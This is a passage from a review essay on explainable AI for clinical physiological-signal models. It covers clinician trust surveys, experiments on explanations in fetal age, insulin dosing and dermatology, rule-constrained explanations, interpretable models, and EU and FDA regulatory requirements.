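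### What clinicians say and what authors assume

Reviews from 2026 disagree about how much interpretability matters. In *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026) call limited interpretability probably the most frequently raised limitation of deep-learning ECG analysis. They expect physicians to hesitate when it is unclear whether a model relies on physiology or on an artefact, especially for conditions that doctors don't normally diagnose from an ECG. In *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) name generalisability, bias, privacy and regulation as the critical challenges. Wang and colleagues list three barriers in anaesthesia: poor fit with clinical workflow, no demonstrated benefit to patients, and limited interpretability. They consider workflow arguably the most immediate,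 because doctors ignore even accurate alerts that come at the wrong moment.

Other papers assume that opacity is a barrier. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, warn that uninterpretable networks can lead to overdoses and loss of trust, but their experiments measure neither. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* states that complexity hinders adoption because clinicians do not regard complex models as transparent. Its experiment compared three displays for a model that predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube, and clinicians preferred a SHAP heat map of changes over time. This result helps designers choose between explanations, but it doesn't show that clinicians would reject the model without one.

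Surveys find that clinicians want explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust (95% confidence interval 67% to 88%). Only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The study interprets the 32-point gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the two questions measure different things. A clinician who doubts that AI is accurate may want evidence of accuracy instead. In surveys summarised by Shaulian and colleagues, cardiologists generally view AI favourably but have concerns about validation, transparency, unfamiliar methods and trust in automated advice.

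Clinicians may also like an explanation for the wrong reason. The cardiovascular staff interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP, and many said its explanations matched their experience. One clinician was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, ranked first because it was the obvious guess. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is. Their approval reflects how plausible the explanations seemed, so an explanation that exposed a fault in the model might well have been less popular.

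Clinicians' stated views of explanations can also differ from how they use them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated cases in which the AI's advice was sometimes unsafe. Physicians paid more attention to unsafe advice than to safe advice, but they did not look appreciably more at the explanations for it. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

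### Opaque numbers that clinicians already use

Anaesthetists already act on unexplained numbers that software computes from physiological signals. A BIS (bispectral index) monitor turns the EEG into a score from 0 to 100 for the depth of anaesthesia, and a pulse oximeter turns light absorption into blood oxygen saturation. Wang and colleagues cite both as opaque outputs that clinicians accept because there is enough evidence of benefit. BIS is the better example, since the physics of pulse oximetry is well known, even if few users could derive a reading. Wang and colleagues add that doctors adopted general anaesthetics long before anyone understood how they work.

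The Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure during surgery, has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wang and colleagues describe it as deployed but opaque, and rate its integration into practice as low. Opacity did not prevent clearance, though it may have contributed to the index's limited use. Their evidence cannot separate the effect of opacity from that of poor workflow fit or doubts about benefit.

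EAGLE, a large trial of an ECG classifier, shows more directly that clinicians will act on a deep network's output. As Shaulian and colleagues describe it, primary care clinicians received AI screening results for low ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out per beat) through the electronic health record. They diagnosed more new cases within 90 days than clinicians who did not receive the results. They also ordered more heart ultrasound scans for patients with a positive result, without substantially increasing the total number of scans. Shaulian and colleagues list limited interpretability as a weakness of such networks, but these clinicians still used the results.

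Acting on a positive screen was fairly safe because the ultrasound could confirm or correct it before treatment. Changing a drug dose because of a blood pressure estimate is riskier, unless someone first checks the pressure with a cuff. EAGLE also did not establish whether the additional diagnoses led to better treatment or longer lives.

### Why doctors do not rely on cuffless blood pressure devices

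Cardiovascular Business' *Cuffless blood pressure measurement devices* reports on an analysis in *JAMA Cardiology* by Yang and colleagues, who conclude that the devices are not ready for clinical use. The main barrier in this account is unproven accuracy. In recent studies, none of the cuffless devices on sale to consumers had passed validation, and 75% to 80% of home blood pressure devices in general had not passed either. Many cuffless devices use algorithms to estimate pressure from optical or electrical signals, so if opacity were the main obstacle, it should be prominent among the objections to them.

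Manufacturers publish accuracy figures, but according to Yang and colleagues, these usually come from comparing the devices with pressure inside an artery or with readings from seated people. They consider neither comparison appropriate for validation and call for comparisons with home monitoring and with cuffs worn throughout the day. Their objection also applies to many of the research models that use VitalDB, where arterial catheters measured the pressure. Independent researchers have generally not confirmed the manufacturers' claims. Skin tone and blood pressure medication may also affect the readings.

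The remaining barriers on the list, which does not include interpretability, are practical. Clinics would have to store and review a large volume of readings, and US insurers pay too little for monitoring outside the clinic.

The main barrier to clinical use is prediction error. When QUMPHY's best network predicts a blood pressure of 142 mmHg for a new patient, the true value could be anywhere from about 112 to 172. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the prediction would not narrow that range.

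Yang and colleagues also worry about too much adoption. They suggest the most important concern may be that clinicians misuse cuffless devices, because many do not know the devices lack validation. Some confuse FDA clearance, which indicates safety and equivalence to similar devices, with proof of accuracy. A persuasive explanation on the screen could make this misuse worse.

### Experiments with clinicians

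The third premise, that explanations supply useful understanding, is the easiest to test because researchers can compare the decisions clinicians make when given a prediction with and without an explanation. Two recent experiments did this with regression models, although neither used raw physiological signals.

#### Estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that estimates gestational age from ultrasound images. The network compares parts of an image with parts of its training images and can show the clinician the matches and a heat map. Because this explanation is built into the model, the experiment tests the value of explanations in general but does not test SHAP or any other post-hoc method.

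Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each assessed 65 images in three stages. Their MAE was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the network's prediction, and 14.3 days with the prediction and explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. Given the reported spreads, the effect of explanations could have ranged from reducing the error by about 7 days to increasing it by about 4, so ten participants were too few to rule out a useful effect.

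Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far the clinicians moved towards the network's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (network's estimate − first estimate)

A clinician who first says 200 days, sees a prediction of 220 and settles on 213 has given the prediction a weight of 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, which was not a significant change. Confidence rose significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but trust did not. After the study, the participants were less comfortable with using such algorithms in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3). This drop is the opposite of what the adoption argument implies, though the predictions may have contributed to it as much as the explanations did.

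Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who they would be.

On its own, the network had an error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to copy its answers. Estimating age by eye is an unusual task for sonographers, who normally measure the fetus. Experts doing their usual work might have added more to the network's estimate.

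#### Choosing an insulin dose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, using health-record data that include past glucose readings and insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and a list of the most influential factors. The researchers left at least a week between rounds and compared each answer with the dose chosen by three specialists.

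The average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 with the recommendation and then to 0.89 with the explanation. The second drop, of 0.12 units, was not statistically significant and is less than the smallest dose increment on an ordinary insulin pen. Average confidence, however, rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 out of 10. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly between the first and last rounds, while more experienced clinicians hardly changed.

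In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly made the explanations faulty by shuffling the factors and their scores, but left the recommended doses unchanged. The benefit of assistance, measured by a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank or became harm, particularly among junior clinicians. Clinicians therefore read and respond to explanations, which makes unfaithful ones dangerous.

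#### Classifiers and the order of the test

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a classifier experiment with a similar design. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with AI predictions, and finally with both predictions and saliency maps. The table compares the three results.

| Task | Clinicians | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
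|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age (MAE, days) | 10 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Insulin dose (MAE, units) | 8 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Brain scans (accuracy) | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Clinicians did slightly better with explanations in all three, though none of the improvements was statistically significant. Explanations might have a modest benefit that larger studies would detect. But clinicians always saw the explanations last, so they may also have improved through practice or a further look at the case.

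*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by assigning each participant to one type of explanation. In one experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from a classifier. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model.

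AI assistance raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 11.5%. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanations (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant. The written explanations did make physicians' confidence correspond better to their accuracy.

Incorrect predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. Their low starting accuracy of 11.5% probably contributed too, because it left little room for a decline. In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Written explanations helped them most when the classifier was right (+13.4 points, compared with +8.6 for the prediction alone) and hurt them most when it was wrong (−21.1 points, compared with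 −14.6).

The order of the information also mattered. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who answered correctly only when the AI was correct was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. This is harder with a blood pressure regressor, because a doctor usually has no independent estimate of the patient's pressure at that moment.

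Some studies have found clearer benefits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In one of the 11, explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. The effect of explanations therefore probably depends on the task and the design, so developers cannot assume a benefit.

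None of these experiments tested SHAP or a saliency map for a regressor that reads an ECG or a pulse wave. They also don't show whether patients fare better with explanations. Wang and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial that compared AI with and without explanations on outcomes around surgery.

### Explanations edited to agree with experts

The insulin explanations are unusual because He and colleagues changed the explanation method until specialists approved of its results. It estimates the influence of single factors and pairs of factors by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs, much as KernelSHAP does. They added penalties for breaking medical rules:

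quantity to minimise = misfit to the network + Σ λₖ × violation of rule k

where λₖ sets how strictly the method enforces each rule. One rule concerns the link between glucose and insulin. In one case, a patient's lunchtime dose had been cut from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for less insulin at the next lunch. With the rule in place, it counted as a reason for more.

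The specialists agreed more often with the edited explanations, judging 74.3% of the items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the insulin network had not changed. If the original negative score was a sampling error, the rule may have corrected it, but if the network lowered the dose in response to the rise in glucose, the rule hid a dangerous fault. Prendin and colleagues were able to find a reversed insulin effect because nothing forced their SHAP scores to follow medical knowledge.

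The penalties cannot improve the explanation's fit to the network's sampled outputs, because the method now gives up some of that fit to agree with the rules. Testing the edited explanations by altering the network's inputs would show how much faithfulness they lost. If the network breaks a medical rule, developers should correct the network, because it determines the dose the patient receives.

### Validate, simplify or audit

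Researchers who doubt the adoption argument disagree about what to do instead. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating models thoroughly, inside and outside the hospital where they were developed, as a more direct way to achieve the goals of explainability. Nicolson and colleagues quote this position when they argue for testing explanations on people. Ghassemi also co-authored the dermatology experiment.

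Validation provides information that an explanation cannot. Shaulian and colleagues describe an ECG classifier for weak pumping of the heart that missed many cases in a new population because its original decision threshold did not suit that population. The remedy was local recalibration, and an explanation map over the ECG would not have shown how far to move the threshold. They argue that calibration, results for subgroups, uncertainty estimates and monitoring after deployment may matter more than a convincing visual explanation. This fits the finding that faithful explanations can accompany wrong predictions.

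Defenders of explanation reply that validation can miss faults too, such as the reversed insulin effects in glucose regressors with low errors. An auditor can use explanations to decide where to look. Nicolson and colleagues note, however, that other researchers found explanations ineffective at detecting misleading correlations. An auditor should therefore use an explanation to find a suspect input, then change that input to test whether the model responds wrongly. Bedside clinicians don't need to see any explanation for this use.

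#### Readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read rather than explanations of opaque ones. A simple explanation of a complex model must differ from it in some cases, because otherwise it could replace the model. In those cases, the user gets the wrong reason for the prediction. This objection applies to a compromise that Wang and colleagues describe as increasingly popular, in which a complex model makes the prediction and the clinician sees a simplified logistic regression.

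*Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites Rudin and reports that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. But it explains its own classifier with SHAP, which is the kind of post-hoc explanation Rudin argues against.

Readable models are usually criticised for being less accurate. Wang and colleagues put the possible loss at 5% to 10% of a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients, but they also cite several anaesthesia studies in which a form of logistic regression came close to or matched complex models. QUMPHY's comparison suggests that blood pressure models lose little accuracy in new patients when they use features instead of the raw waveform. But its best feature model was a Gaussian process, which is also hard to read, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a simple formula would lose.

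#### Interpretable components for wearables

Kuschel and colleagues tried to explain a deep network in familiar terms without losing its accuracy. Their title mentions "inherently interpretable components", but the network is an ordinary opaque one and the explanation is post-hoc. The method splits wrist-sensor recordings into physiologically meaningful parts. For example, it splits heart rate into an average level and the variation between beats, and skin conductance into a slow level, slow changes and quick responses. The parts add up to the original signals, so the network needs no retraining.

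To explain a prediction, the method gives each of the d components a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and minimises

(1/d) Σ wᵢ + 25 × max(0, |M(x_w) − M(x)| − 0.01)

Here M(x) is the network's output for the original signals, and M(x_w) is its output for signals rebuilt from the weighted components. The first term removes as many components as possible. The second term penalizes output changes of more than 0.01. A fixed baseline from the training data is always kept, so removing the heart rate components leaves an average heart rate rather than zero.

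The method would also work on a regressor, with a tolerance of perhaps 2 mmHg, but Kuschel and colleagues tested it only on two classifiers. One distinguished lying down from stepping in 14 people. The other detected epileptic seizures in 37 patients, using equal numbers of windows with and without a seizure. The table compares their accuracy with that of two models that use simpler inputs.

| Model | Input | Lying or stepping | Seizure or no seizure |
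|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | Raw signals | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Small network explained with SHAP | Summary statistics | 95.4% | 82.6% |
| Linear model | Average of each component | 81.1% | 63.6% |

The linear model, the only interpretable one, did much worse. But it was a weak baseline, because averaging each component over the whole window discards nearly all its timing information. Kuschel and colleagues did not try a short decision tree or a linear model with better features. For the stepping task, they also used the evaluation data to decide when to stop training the deep network, so its 99.0% result is probably too high.

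Their explanations did capture something the stepping network used. When they removed the most important component, about half of the predictions changed class, which left the network no better than guessing. When they removed the components rated as unimportant, only 0.2% changed. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method's weights are set to keep the output the same.

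### What regulators require

Regulation could make explanations necessary even if clinicians didn't need them. Wang and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act makes explainability a basic requirement for medical decision support, and that approval is getting harder for opaque models. Shaulian and colleagues list different duties for high-risk systems. Their list includes risk management, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale, but not explanations of individual predictions.

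The text of the Act is closer to the second account. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article does not prescribe SHAP scores, saliency maps or any other explanation method. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

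Wang and colleagues say that the FDA's framework for medical software requires "interpretable, auditable performance characteristics". Evidence of a device's performance can be clear and auditable even if nobody can explain any of its individual predictions. The FDA has cleared the Hypotension Prediction Index, which Wang and colleagues call opaque. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding guiding principles on transparency, under which manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic.

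US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses a signal from a device such as an ECG machine. A regressor that estimates blood pressure from an ECG or a pulse wave therefore cannot qualify, however well the software explains each reading.
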